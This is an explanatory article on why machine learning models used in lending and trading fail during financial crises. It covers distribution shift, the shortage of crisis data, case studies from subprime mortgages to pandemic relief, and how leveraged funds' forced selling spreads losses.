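# How machine learning models in finance can detect and withstand a financial crisis

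## What a financial crisis does to a learned model

Banks, funds and insurers use machine learning models to estimate future outcomes from past records. A learned model is a function whose parameters have been fitted to data. It takes inputs such as a borrower's income and credit history and produces an output such as a probability of default. Its accuracy depends on new data resembling the data it was fitted to. A financial crisis is a period in which asset prices fall steeply, borrowers default in large numbers, or markets and lenders stop working normally. During a crisis, new data tend to differ from the data used to fit the model, and errors cost the most.

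Lenders use learned models to score applicants by risk and to estimate losses on loan portfolios. Asset managers use them to forecast returns and choose trades. Dealers in options and other derivatives (contracts whose value depends on another asset) use them to set prices and to hedge (hold positions whose gains offset possible losses elsewhere). *Black-box model risk in finance* (Cohen, Snow and Szpruch, 2021) distinguishes two ways of using neural networks for pricing and hedging. A network may speed up a calculation that a hand-built pricing model already defines, in which case it can train on simulated prices and its faults are largely those of the hand-built model. Or it may learn prices, hedges and risks directly from market history, in which case its results depend heavily on the period it was trained on.

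Three standard measures describe a portfolio's performance and risk. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of returns. Drawdown is the fall in a portfolio's value from its latest peak. Value-at-risk is the loss that a portfolio should exceed with only a small, stated probability over a stated period, such as a 1% chance in one trading day. Analysts usually estimate all three from past data, and data from a calm period makes the portfolio look better on each of them.

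### How crisis data differ

Volatility, the size of price swings, rises first and most visibly. In March 2026, after the United States and Israel began strikes on Iran, the one-month volatility of the S&P 500 index of large US companies was about 21%, more than 5 points above its 20-year median, according to Newsmax's *Volatility Funds Flip the Script on March Selloff* (2026). *It's been a volatile month on Wall Street* (Towfighi, 2026) reports that the VIX, an index of the volatility that option prices imply for the coming month, passed 30. This episode was moderate compared with 2008 or 2020.

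Correlations also change. Assets that usually move separately start to fall together, and hedges stop working. Ten of the S&P 500's eleven sectors fell that month, by 8.3% on average, and a portfolio of 60% stocks and 40% bonds did almost as badly as stocks alone, according to Mint's *Wall Street is finishing the worst quarter for stocks in four years* (2026). Investors normally buy bonds when a global event threatens the economy, but this time investors sold bonds too. AP's *The war in Iran has shaken up financial markets* (2026) attributes the sell-off to oil prices, which raised the prospect of inflation.

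A portfolio of 60% stocks and 40% bonds, with stock volatility of 20% and bond volatility of 8%, has a volatility of about 11.5% if the correlation between the two is −0.3. If the correlation rises to +0.5 and nothing else changes, the portfolio's volatility rises by about a fifth, to 13.9%. A model that took its correlation from ordinary years would miss that increase even if it forecast the volatility of each asset perfectly.

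In a financial crisis, markets lose liquidity, the ability to sell quickly at close to the last price. In July 2026, the highly leveraged hedge fund Situational Awareness had to meet margin calls, which are lenders' demands for more collateral, and sold most of its stock portfolio to its rival Citadel at a 10% discount, according to Bloomberg's *Hedge Funds Take Big Hit in July After Bruising AI Selloff*. Earlier that year, some large private-credit funds had capped withdrawals, according to NewsX's *How Iran War Is Sending Shockwaves Through Wall Street* (2026). A trading model trained on recorded prices typically treats each one as a price at which its user could have traded, which is false at such times.

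In credit, defaults rise as borrowers lose income, and lenders lose more on each default as collateral falls in value. Governments and central banks also step in, sometimes with measures that have no precedent in the training data. On 9 April 2025, the US announced a ninety-day pause in tariffs (Bank for International Settlements, 2025). The announcement sent share prices up sharply within hours, and a model could not have predicted its timing from past prices.

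### Distribution shift, in two forms

All of these are cases of distribution shift, in which the data a model is used on follow a different probability distribution from the data it was trained on. If x is the inputs (income, credit score, debts) and y is the outcome (default or repayment), their joint distribution is the product of P(x), how often each kind of applicant appears, and P(y|x), the chance of each outcome for that kind of applicant. In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. In concept shift, P(y|x) changes, so applicants with the same inputs become more or less likely to default.

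Terminology in the literature is inconsistent. The survey *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists "conditional shift" and "population drift" as synonyms for a change in P(y|x), while other writers use "population drift" for a change in who applies. It is therefore safer to check the formula a paper gives than to rely on the term it uses.

In *Probabilistic Rule Models as Diagnostic Layers*, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025) compared mortgages from before and after the 2008 crisis, using the records of Fannie Mae, a government-backed buyer of US home loans. The overall default rate fell from 2.88% for loans from the second quarter of 2006 to 0.58% for loans from the second quarter of 2010. Lesnik and Schäfer attribute most of the drop to stricter lending, which had removed high-risk applicants from the pool. This change in the pool is an example of covariate shift.

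The analysis of concept shift covered borrowers with a FICO score (the standard US credit score) below 706. A model trained on the 2006 loans predicted an average default probability of 2.4% for the 2010 borrowers in this band, but 2.77% of them defaulted. The model had already accounted for the 2010 group's lower debts and other better characteristics, so the gap suggests that a borrower with given characteristics had become riskier. The raw default rate for the band, however, fell from 6.36% to 2.77%, and an analyst with only those two numbers would have concluded that low-score borrowers had become safer.

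The remaining gap is only 0.37 points, and both authors have posts at Stratyfy, a software vendor. The gap is also a residual, so it could appear without any concept shift if the 2010 borrowers differed in ways the records leave out. Validation methods share this weakness. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), which deals with credit models that have become worse at separating good borrowers from bad, also attributes to concept shift whatever composition change and covariate shift cannot explain.

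Covariate shift can cause errors even though the relation that the model learned still holds, because the model may not have learned it accurately for all inputs. Models are usually least accurate where training examples were few, and a crisis moves many cases into those regions.

### Regimes and slow drift

A regime is a period when market or credit data behave in a roughly stable way. Two regimes, calm and crisis, are enough for most arguments about learned models, although real markets surely have more. Analysts can't observe a regime directly, so they infer it from measures such as volatility or default rates.

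Only some distribution shifts are changes of regime. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines a drift by its start and end points, and its width as the distance between them. An abrupt drift has a width of zero. In a gradual drift, old and new conditions coexist for a while before the new ones take over. In an incremental drift, the distribution moves continuously, with no clear before and after. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives the change in consumer behaviour during the COVID-19 pandemic as an example of abrupt drift, and adds recurrent drift, in which old conditions come back. A crisis typically starts with an abrupt drift and ends with a partly recurrent one, because calm conditions return but are seldom exactly the same as before.

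Slow drift can also be large. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues, 2026) trained models on the US online lender LendingClub's 2013 loans and tested them on its 2016 loans. The default rate rose from 15.6% to 23.3%, although there was no crisis in between. The models still ranked borrowers about as well as before, but their probabilities no longer matched the actual default rate. Applying the same correction to every score on the log-odds scale removed most of the mismatch. Shoeibi and colleagues could not identify the cause from the public data, and their correction used the outcomes of the 2016 loans, which a lender learns only later. A lender can often wait for those outcomes when drift is slow, but in a crisis it may suffer losses before the outcomes are known.

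### The error-gap identity

Suppose a model makes wrong predictions at one rate in calm periods and at a higher rate in crises. How much worse will it do in use than its training record suggests? Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, gives an exact answer that takes three lines of algebra. Let s be the share of crisis observations in the training data and u their share in use. Then

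error in training = (1 − s) × calm error + s × crisis error

error in use = (1 − u) × calm error + u × crisis error

Subtract the first line from the second, collect terms, and the result is

error in use − error in training = (u − s) × (crisis error − calm error).

"Error in training" here means the error on fresh data with the same mix of regimes as the training period, so overfitting is a separate, additional problem.

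Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time in calm markets and 40% of the time in crises, and crises make up 5% of its training data. Its error in training is 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 40% = 11.5%. If crises make up 30% of the period in which it is used, its error rises to 0.70 × 10% + 0.30 × 40% = 19%. The model and its accuracy within each regime have not changed, so the 7.5-point rise comes entirely from the 25-point increase in crisis share, multiplied by the 30-point difference in error between crises and calm markets.

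The identity assumes that the new crisis resembles the old ones. If it does not, the identity needs another term, equal to the crisis share in use times the difference between the new crisis error and the old. If the model were wrong 50% of the time in the new crisis, that term would add 0.30 × 10 = 3 points and bring the total error to 22%.

The builder of a model cannot control u, the crisis share in use, but can at least partly control the difference between crisis error and calm error by choosing the inputs and training method. History sets the training share s, though the builder can give crisis observations more weight.

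If the builder keeps the same model and only reweights its record to a crisis share of 30%, the reported error rises to 19% and the gap disappears, but the model is wrong as often as before. Only refitting under the new weights can change the model, and that usually makes it less accurate in calm periods. Suppose the refitted model is wrong 13% of the time in calm periods and 30% in a crisis. With a crisis share of 30%, its error is 18.1%, a little better than the original model's 19%. With a share of 5%, its error is 13.9%, clearly worse than the original's 11.5%. The two models have the same error at a crisis share of about 23%, so the choice between them depends on a forecast of u. Poudel tests the identity on ten stock indices but leaves open how to forecast u.

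### Why 25 years of data hold so few crises

Twenty-five years of daily prices come to about 6,300 rows, but the days within one crisis are not independent evidence about crises, because they share a cause, a set of institutions under strain and a policy response.

Poudel's framework gives a rough count of the independent observations in such a dataset. Suppose the market switches between calm and crisis with fixed daily probabilities, using illustrative values of 0.1% for entering a crisis and 1% for leaving one. Calm spells then last about four years on average and crises about five months, so the 6,300 rows contain about 570 crisis days in five or six episodes. To count nearly independent observations, Poudel cuts the data into blocks of length ln(n × C) / g, where n is the number of rows, g is the sum of the two switching probabilities and C is g divided by the smaller of them. The block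 length here is ln(6,300 × 11) / 0.011, or about 1,014 days, so the 25 years yield six blocks. The formula is conservative because it is meant to support a guarantee, and a model can certainly learn more than six things about ordinary daily movements. But six seems about right as the number of independent observations of how crises unfold.

Collecting data more often does not help a model learn much about crises. Minute-by-minute prices add rows but no new crises, and adding more stocks helps little when they all fall together. Cohen and colleagues write that financial data are often not "large" in the directions needed. There is only one history to learn from, and nobody can observe the crises that nearly happened. Older data include more crises, but from markets with different rules and participants.

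The scarcity of crisis data also biases the fit. If crises make up 5% of the training data, cutting the error in calm periods by 1 point lowers the average error by 0.95 points, while cutting the error in crises by 10 points lowers it by only 0.5. Minimising average error therefore favours the small improvement in calm periods over the large one in crises.

Estimates of the crisis error are imprecise for the same reason. If the 570 crisis days were independent draws, an estimated error rate of 40% would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points. But if the true error rate varies between crises with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error from six crises is at least 4 points, however many days each contains.

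Shuffling the data before choosing a test set can hide the problem entirely, because days from the same crisis end up in both the training set and the test set. Marco Taboga's lecture *Domain shift* (2021), on StatLect, demonstrates the effect with a model of inflation. With shuffled data, the model explained between 52% and 67% of the variation in each of five test sets. Taboga then made each test set one continuous block of time. Four blocks gave similar results, but on the earliest the model did worse than a constant prediction, with an R-squared (the share of variation explained) of −0.67. He suspects a structural break near the start of the data. One block out of five is weak evidence about inflation, but it shows that a shuffled test can hide a period in which the model does badly.

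When the training data contain no crisis, more calm data cannot help. Suppose two worlds have identical calm periods, but a sharp fall in a crisis tends to continue in one and reverse in the other. Calm data cannot distinguish them, so any model trained only on such data must do badly in at least one. Poudel proves more generally that, regardless of sample size, the unavoidable excess error is the probability of entering a crisis times a measure of how far crisis data differ from calm data. Once the training data include some crises, the worst-case excess error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent blocks, not the number of rows.

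Any claim that a model can withstand a crisis rests on only a few real episodes, and some of those since 2007 were milder or much shorter than a full crisis.

| Date | Episode | Main change in the data |
|---|---|---|
| August 2007 | Losses at quantitative equity funds | Similar stock portfolios fell together |
| September 2008 onwards | Global banking crisis | Defaults, volatility and correlations rose; funding dried up |
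| 6 May 2010 | Flash crash | US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes |
| March 2020 | Pandemic shutdown | Volatility jumped; incomes fell; governments intervened on a large scale |
| 2022 | Interest-rate rises | Stocks and bonds fell together |
| March to May 2023 | US bank failures | Depositors withdrew funds within days |
| April 2025 | Tariff shock | Volatility jumped; a policy reversal followed within days |
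| March 2026 | Iran war and oil shock | Oil prices surged; stocks and bonds fell together |
| July 2026 | Rout in AI shares | Momentum trades and crowded positions reversed |

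## How lending models fail in a crisis

A lending model estimates, usually on the day of application, the chance that a borrower will default within the next year or two. The estimate stays accurate only if lenders keep choosing borrowers the same way, those borrowers face similar economic conditions, and losing a job leads to missed payments as often as it used to. Before 2008, US mortgage lenders changed how they chose borrowers, and house prices then fell. In 2020, government intervention made job losses less likely to lead to defaults.

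### How a credit score changes its meaning

The best-documented case is US subprime lending (mortgages to people with weak credit records). *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) separates two kinds of information about a borrower. Hard information is what an outsider can verify, such as a FICO score or the loan-to-value ratio (the loan divided by the value of the home). Soft information is what a loan officer learns from an interview or a close look at the file, for example that the borrower's job is insecure or that the appraiser has inflated the value of the home.

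A lender that keeps its loans bears the loss when they default, so it has reason to pay officers to interview doubtful applicants and turn some away. A default model trained on the resulting loans learns how often accepted borrowers with a credit score of 600, for example, default. That rate is low partly because an officer has already rejected the riskiest applicants. The lender may later start selling its loans to investors, who bundle them into securities. Investors can't verify soft information, such as an officer's impression of an applicant, so they pay the same for any two loans with the same hard information and interest rate. The interviews now cost the lender more than they earn it, so it stops holding them. Even if the applicants with a score of 600 are the same people as before, those who get loans are now more likely to default. P(y|x), the probability of default given a borrower's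 hard information, has risen with no change in x, which is concept shift.

The share of subprime loans that lenders sold on in this way rose from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006. Over the same years, the share of the variation in new loans' interest rates explained by the FICO score and the loan-to-value ratio rose from 3% to almost 50%, which suggests that lenders had stopped using much other information. The published version, *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015), explains that lenders gained from making loans that looked good on the characteristics investors saw, even when other characteristics pointed to a worse borrower.

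To measure the damage, Rajan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression (a formula that turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability) to about 268,000 loans from 1997 to 2000. The inputs were the credit score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate, the type of loan and whether the borrower had documented income and assets. They then used the same weights to predict defaults within two years for each later year's loans. The table gives the results from the 2009 draft, where the predicted rate is the actual rate minus the average error.

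| Year of loan | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Actual ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 1.3 |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 1.5 |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 1.7 |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 2.3 |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 3.3 |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 4.3 |

The predicted rate halved between 2001 and 2004. Average credit scores were rising, so the loans looked safer while the gap between the predicted and actual rates widened. The figure for 2006 is probably too low, because the data end in May 2008, when many of that year's loans were less than two years old.

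Falling house prices clearly contributed to the model's errors in the last two years, but they can't explain the earlier ones. When Rajan and colleagues refitted the model each year on all earlier loans, the error for 2006 loans fell from 25.5 to 15.1 percentage points. Adding the actual change in state house prices over the following two years, which no lender could have known, reduced it to 6.1 points. Refitting absorbs some of the effect of lenders' changed behaviour, so the remaining 6.1 points don't capture all of that effect. For loans made from 2001 to 2004, house prices kept rising over the following two years, yet the model without refitting underpredicted defaults on those loans too.

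Two further checks support the soft-information explanation. Soft information should matter most for borrowers who documented little, and the yearly refitted model's error on 2006 loans was larger for low-documentation loans (20.1 points) than for fully documented ones (9.8 points). A model fitted and tested using only low-documentation loans from before 2001 had an average error of about 1 point, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

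Rajan and colleagues' explanation, which blames private securitisation, is less convincing as a general theory of why default models fail. Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, used mortgages from across the credit spectrum made between 2004 and 2016. They trained a logistic regression and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on each year's loans, then used each model to predict defaults among every year's loans. Both kinds of model could badly mispredict the number of defaults, including for loans made after 2008, when private securitisation had almost vanished.

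Kiefer and Mayock attribute the failures to changes in house prices after the loan is made. A small down payment is much riskier if prices then fall, because a borrower in trouble may not be able to sell the house for enough to repay the loan. Prices rose after most 2005 purchases and crashed after those in 2007, yet the buyers' applications could look the same. Both accounts may be right about the subprime boom, since house prices alone can't easily explain the gap between low-documentation and full-documentation loans. But only Kiefer and Mayock's account implies that models will keep failing even when lenders screen carefully.

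### A regulator's model that nobody refitted

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgage debt in mid-2008. Their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), set part of their required capital with a stress test, a calculation of the losses a firm would suffer in an assumed bad scenario. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three quarters of the two companies' business.

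Each quarter, OFHEO ran the companies' current loans through a statistical model of default and early repayment. The model projected ten years of cash flows, assuming house prices would move as they had in one depressed US region between 1984 and 1993. The companies needed enough capital to stay solvent throughout, plus a 30% margin.

OFHEO had estimated the model on loans made between 1979 and 1997. It used the model from the third quarter of 2002 to the second quarter of 2008 without re-estimating it or adding variables, although lending practices were visibly changing. During the crisis, actual defaults were four to five times the predicted number. Both companies had reported far more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters. In September 2008 the government took control of them, and the Treasury eventually put $187.5 billion into them.

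Frame and colleagues found that updating OFHEO's model would have helped. When they re-estimated it every quarter on a rolling sample of loans, predicted defaults began to climb steeply in 2005. Adding credit scores and documentation, which the original model lacked, improved the forecasts further. With both changes, the test would have shown a shortage of capital about a year before the government takeover, whereas the original model still implied in mid-2008 that the companies had enough. The warning would have been useful but late. The exercise was also done in hindsight, and it used a commercial dataset because the companies did not publish loan-level records at the time.

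The scenario was also too mild. House prices fell by 11% from peak to trough in the test and by 18% in reality. Worse, the test assumed that prices would rise for the first ten quarters, just when new mortgages become more likely to default. With the actual path of prices after 2006 as the scenario, the updated model would have shown a shortage at the end of 2006, almost two years before the takeover. Nobody knew that path in 2006, so the extra time is better read as the effect of replacing a weak scenario than as a warning OFHEO could have had.

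Two rules of the test made matters worse. The law required OFHEO to disclose the test in full, and the agency published every scenario and coefficient in the government's official gazette, which made revisions slow. Frame and colleagues suggest this is one reason the agency made no revisions. The test also covered only loans the companies already held, while the loans that contributed most to their failure dated from 2007 and 2008. Even a perfect default model would have missed those loans until the companies bought them.

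### The right order and the wrong level

A default model ranks borrowers from safest to riskiest and estimates each one's probability of default. The model is well calibrated if these estimates match the default rates that follow. In a crisis, the estimates can become badly wrong while the ranking stays almost as accurate as before.

A hypothetical lender has $300 million in one-year loans, split equally between three risk bands. Its model predicts that 2% of borrowers overall will default, but in a recession 6% do, with defaults at three times the predicted rate in every band. When a borrower defaults, the lender loses half the principal and all the interest. Its funding and running costs are 5% of the amount lent. For a default probability p, the break-even interest rate r, at which repayments just cover the amount lent plus these costs, solves (1 − p) × (1 + r) + 0.5 × p = 1.05.

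| Risk band | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Break-even interest at predicted rate | Break-even interest at actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5% | 1.5% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| Middle | 1.5% | 4.5% | 5.8% | 7.6% |
| High | 4.0% | 12.0% | 7.3% | 12.5% |

The usual measure of ranking is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, with ties counting as half. If defaults had matched the model's predictions, its AUC would have been 0.70. With three times as many defaults, it is 0.71, so a validation report that tracked only the AUC would show a slight improvement.

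Provisions, the money a lender sets aside for expected losses, should equal the amount lent times the default rate times the share lost on each default. With the model's predicted default rate of 2%, provisions are $300 million × 2% × 50% = $3 million. At the actual rate of 6%, the lender needs $9 million. If falling collateral values raise the loss on each default to 60%, it needs $10.8 million.

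Pricing errors are largest in the riskiest band. A lender that charges those borrowers 7.3%, expecting to break even, falls about $4.60 short on every $100 lent. The same tripling of risk costs only about 55 cents per $100 in the safest band. Over the whole loan book, the shortfall is $6.8 million, which is the missing $6 million of provisions plus the interest the extra defaulters never paid.

The effect on approvals depends on how the lender uses the model. A rule that rejects anyone with a predicted default rate above 5% approves the whole high-risk band, although 12% of those borrowers will default. A rule that accepts the safest two thirds of applicants selects the same people whether or not the overall level of predicted defaults is right. But 3% of them default instead of the expected 1%, so the lender has set aside too little to cover its losses.

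Real credit scores behaved much like this in the subprime boom. In *Credit Scoring and Loan Default*, Bhardwaj and Sengupta (2015) studied more than seven million subprime mortgages made between 2000 and 2006. They compared the chance of avoiding default in adjacent FICO score bands among loans from the same period, so that both bands faced the same economy. After adjusting for other loan features and local conditions, they found that a higher score indicated a safer borrower about as reliably in the later loans as in the earlier ones, even though far more of the later loans defaulted.

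Without those allowances, the scores did get worse at separating borrowers at the low end of the range. Bhardwaj and Sengupta attribute this to lenders, who in the later years increasingly let a higher score make up for a riskier loan, such as one with a small down payment or no proof of income. A borrower with a score of 620 was then more likely than before to have a risky mortgage, which offset part of the advantage over a borrower with 580.

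Whether that is concept shift depends on the model's inputs. A model that uses only the credit score faces concept shift, because a score of 620 now implies a different risk of default. If the model also uses the down payment and documentation, the mix of loans has changed, but the relation between the inputs and default may not have. Adding an input can therefore turn concept shift into covariate shift, which is easier to handle. This doesn't work for soft information, because it is never recorded in the database.

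As with the LendingClub loans, a single adjustment to all the scores may correct their overall level, but only once there are enough recorded defaults to estimate its size.

### When government support breaks the link

The models' errors before 2008 were all underestimates of defaults. During the pandemic, many models could overestimate them instead. In the United States in 2020, unemployment jumped but credit card arrears fell, whereas a model trained on earlier recessions would have predicted a rise in arrears. Governments had replaced much of the lost income, and lenders had let borrowers postpone payments.

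A hypothetical example shows how the error arises and why it can recur in the opposite direction. A model has learned from past recessions that 2% of borrowers with jobs and 10% of those without default in a year. When unemployment among a lender's customers rises from 5% to 15%, the model's forecast default rate rises from 2.4% to 3.2%. But income support cuts the actual rates to 1% for borrowers with jobs and 3% for those without, so only 1.3% of all borrowers default. The forecast is about two and a half times the actual rate, and a lender that relied on it would have set aside too much money for losses and rejected borrowers who would have repaid.

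The lender now retrains the model on the pandemic year, and the model learns that losing a job hardly affects default. Support then ends, the old default rates return, and unemployment settles at 10%. The retrained model predicts that 1.2% of borrowers will default, but 2.8% do. Concept shift occurs both when support begins and when it ends, because the support policy is not among the model's inputs. The lender would have gotten better predictions by keeping the old model or leaving the pandemic year out of the training data.

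Unlike income support, payment holidays can delay a default without preventing it. Suppose a lender records a default after three missed monthly payments. A borrower who loses a job in March and can't pay from April would normally appear as a default in June. With a three-month holiday from April, the borrower first misses a payment in July and the default appears in September. Until then, the data show a borrower in good standing.

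Rau and Shuaib (2022), in *Do loan default risks change during stress periods?*, show which borrowers took payment holidays. They used the records of 591,400 loans from 2017 to 2021 on a British peer-to-peer platform, a website that matches borrowers with people who want to lend. The loans ran for one to five years and went up to £25,000. From March 2020, as part of the government's support measures, borrowers could take payment holidays on the understanding that these would not seriously harm their credit scores.

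The share of borrowers taking a payment holiday rose steadily as their predicted default probability rose from 10% to 40%, then jumped at around 50%. Rau and Shuaib interpret the jump as caution among people who were unsure whether they could repay, which assumes that borrowers have a fair idea of their own odds. The steady rise is a bigger problem for anyone retraining a model, because holidays hid or delayed missed payments most often among borrowers with higher predicted risk. Data from those months therefore make risky borrowers look safer than they are.

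Rau and Shuaib tested how well six kinds of model, from logistic regression to neural networks, predicted loan default before and during the pandemic. They used loans from quarters that the models had not seen. Random forests and XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of the last, did best in most quarters. XGBoost with 10 inputs beat the version with all 45 in most quarters.

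Defaults on short loans were harder to predict than defaults on long ones, and the difference grew during the pandemic. Rau and Shuaib attribute this to monthly payments, which take a larger part of the borrower's income on a short loan. A sudden loss of income is therefore more likely to cause a default, and lenders cannot predict that loss from the application. Differences in default rates between short and long loans did not account for the result.

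The ranking of the inputs barely changed over the same period. Total debt was the most important input in 75% of the test quarters, both before and during the pandemic, and variables based on the borrower's postcode were always near the bottom. Model validators often check whether such rankings are stable, but that check would have missed the worsening predictions for short loans.

### Do more flexible models cope better?

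The main evidence that lending models fail in a crisis comes from China. On 17 November 2017 the central bank issued draft rules to restrict shadow banking (lending outside the regular banks). Lenders tightened their terms, lending fell and defaults rose. *How do machine learning and non-traditional data affect credit scoring?* (Gambacorta, Huang and colleagues, 2019) uses data on 343,976 personal loans that an online lender made between May and September 2017, and tracks repayments until October 2018.

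The lender calculated its own score with a method based on decision trees, using 20 variables from a database of 300. Gambacorta and colleagues compared this score with two linear models. One used the credit-card data that a bank would normally see, and the other added data from mobile phones and online shopping. In normal times the models performed about equally well. After the shock, the lender's score predicted losses and defaults better than either linear model, though its advantage was smaller for borrowers with a longer credit history. Gambacorta and colleagues suggest that machine learning captures non-linear relations that matter more under stress.

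This is a real test under stress because the shock was largely unexpected and the loans were made before it. But the records cover only about eleven months after the shock and come from one anonymous lender. The shock, a tightening of credit rules, was also much milder than a recession with mass unemployment. About 22% of the loans defaulted, so the borrowers were far riskier than a typical bank's. The finding also only compares scores with each other, and a score that beats its rivals after a shock can still predict too few defaults.

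Kiefer and Mayock, who did look at the number of defaults, got a less encouraging result with US mortgages. Their random forest could be as wrong as the logistic regression in years it was not trained on. Giving the models the actual later path of unemployment, interest rates and house prices did not solve the problem. Training on a mix of good and bad years generally made the logistic regression more stable but did little for the random forest.

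The random forest may have performed poorly partly because of how the study counted defaults. It classed a loan as a default if at least 70% of the trees predicted one, a threshold tuned on loans from 2004, and then added up those loans. A threshold that suits one year's default rate can give the wrong total in another year, even if the trees rank borrowers well. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this way of using random forests than against random forests in general.

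The two studies are compatible. The Chinese lender had data on its customers' spending and phone use that may have shown who was close to trouble. The mortgage models used the usual application data, and a more flexible formula can't identify a cause that is missing from the data.

A much larger recent study supports the same conclusion about data but does not settle how lending models perform under stress. In *The Transformative Role of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data in Banking*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) examined 4.53 million loans that a large Chinese state-owned bank made to 475,325 firms between 2015 and 2023. In July 2019 the bank replaced its officers' credit ratings with a logistic regression. In October 2020 it moved to neural networks and added new data sources such as tax invoices, which show what firms sell to each other. The researchers compared small and medium-sized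 firms, which the bank had known little about, with large firms, before and after the change. They estimate that the new systems cut the smaller firms' default rate by 2.7 percentage points, or almost 30%, and that most of the improvement came with the second step.

The study period includes the pandemic, and Chen and colleagues note that defaults fell despite it. But they estimate the average effect of adopting the technology, not how accurate its forecasts are when conditions worsen. Any pandemic relief that favoured small firms would also have lowered their recorded defaults relative to those of large firms, just as the bank was introducing the new models. Chen and colleagues checked for the effects of other events at the time, but a comparison between firm types can't easily separate the effect of a better model from that of a more generous policy. A direct test would compare the bank's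 predicted default rates with the actual ones, quarter by quarter, through 2020 and after the support ended.

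## How trading models fail together

A trading model's orders move the prices that the model depends on, whereas a default model's forecasts have little direct effect on whether existing borrowers repay. The orders of every other fund that trades the same assets move those prices too. Part of the shock that a trading model faces in a crisis can therefore come from other funds' models, which are often built in much the same way.

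### How forced selling spreads

Funds can end up with similar positions without copying each other. Khandani and Lo point out in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2007) that quantitative funds study the same price history and so find the same patterns, such as the tendency of cheap stocks to beat expensive ones. Many funds also build their portfolios with the same few commercial risk programs. Machine learning does not obviously prevent this, since two flexible models fitted to the same history to minimise the same error will tend to pick up the same patterns. Positions that many funds hold at once are called crowded.

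Crowding does little harm while funds buy and sell at different times, but leverage can force them to sell together. A fund's leverage is the value of its positions divided by its own capital. Suppose one fund has to sell, perhaps because it lost money in an unrelated market. Its sales push prices down, and every fund that holds the same assets loses capital. This raises their leverage above the limit set by their lenders or their own risk rules, so they have to sell too, which pushes prices down further.

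For example, ten funds each hold $100 million of the same stocks, and every $100 million of sales lowers the price by 1%. Each fund has $20 million of capital and $80 million of debt, so its leverage is 5, the most its lender allows. One fund closes and sells everything. The price falls by 1%, which leaves each of the other nine with $99 million of stocks and $19 million of capital, a leverage of 5.2. To get back to 5, each sells $4 million. Their combined sales of $36 million lower the price by another 0.36%, which forces a further, smaller round of sales, and so on.

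If the funds have only $10 million of capital each and a leverage limit of 10, the first 1% fall forces each to sell $9 million instead of $4 million.

| | Leverage of 5 | Leverage of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Price fall from the first fund's sales | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Total price fall | 1.5% | 3.4% |
| Capital lost by each remaining fund at the bottom | 7.6% | 29.7% |
| Capital still missing if the price recovers fully | 0.3% | 5.3% |

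Doubling the leverage roughly quadruples the loss at the bottom. Some of that loss is permanent even if the price recovers fully, because the funds sold as the price fell and hold fewer shares when it rises. With leverage above about 12, the second fall would be larger than the first, and the selling would continue until outside buyers stepped in or the funds had nothing left to sell. A fund that estimated its risk from its own past trades might get the 1% right, but it would not know the other funds' limits.

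Once funds start selling, the quality of their strategy hardly matters. Khandani and Lo imagine a fund that buys every stock with an odd identification number and sells short every stock with an even one (borrows and sells it, hoping to buy it back for less). If several large funds did this and one of them closed its positions in a hurry, the others would lose money, however well the rule normally worked.

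Funds have little reason to prevent this on their own. If all of them agreed to cut leverage, each would gain by quietly keeping its own high, so Khandani and Lo expect any such agreement to fail.

### August 2007

The best-studied case is the week of 6 August 2007. By the following week, some of the most consistently profitable quantitative funds had reported month-to-date losses of 5% to 30%. Most of the worst-hit funds were market-neutral, meaning they balanced stocks they owned against stocks they had sold short, so a general rise or fall in the market should have affected them little.

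Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' records, so they simulated a simple market-neutral strategy on about 3,600 US stocks. Each day it buys the stocks that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better, with larger positions in the stocks furthest from the average. The strategy earns money when prices reverse, but loses money when someone keeps selling the same stocks for days, because it buys them too early. Its losses can therefore reveal a large, unannounced liquidation.

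Khandani and Lo also calculated the results with 8-to-1 leverage, counting both sides of the portfolio, so $25 of capital supports $100 of stocks owned and $100 sold short.

| Date in August 2007 | Strategy without added leverage | Strategy at 8 to 1 | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +0.50% | +2.01% | +2.42% |
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% | +0.62% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% | +1.44% |
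| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% | −2.95% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% | +0.04% |

Even without added leverage, the three-day loss of 6.85% was 7.6 times the standard deviation of three-day returns implied by 2006 data. Yet over the whole week the strategy lost only 0.43%, or 1.72% with leverage if the fund reset its positions to the same size each day.

Most of the losses fell on funds that cut their positions before the rebound. If the leveraged fund had halved its positions before trading opened on Thursday, it would have lost 5.7 points less that day but gained 11.8 points less on Friday, ending the week down 7.8%. If it had sold everything at Thursday's close, it would have lost about 25%. But a manager on Wednesday evening could not have known there would be a rebound on Friday, and a fund that had reached its borrowing limit may have had to cut its positions.

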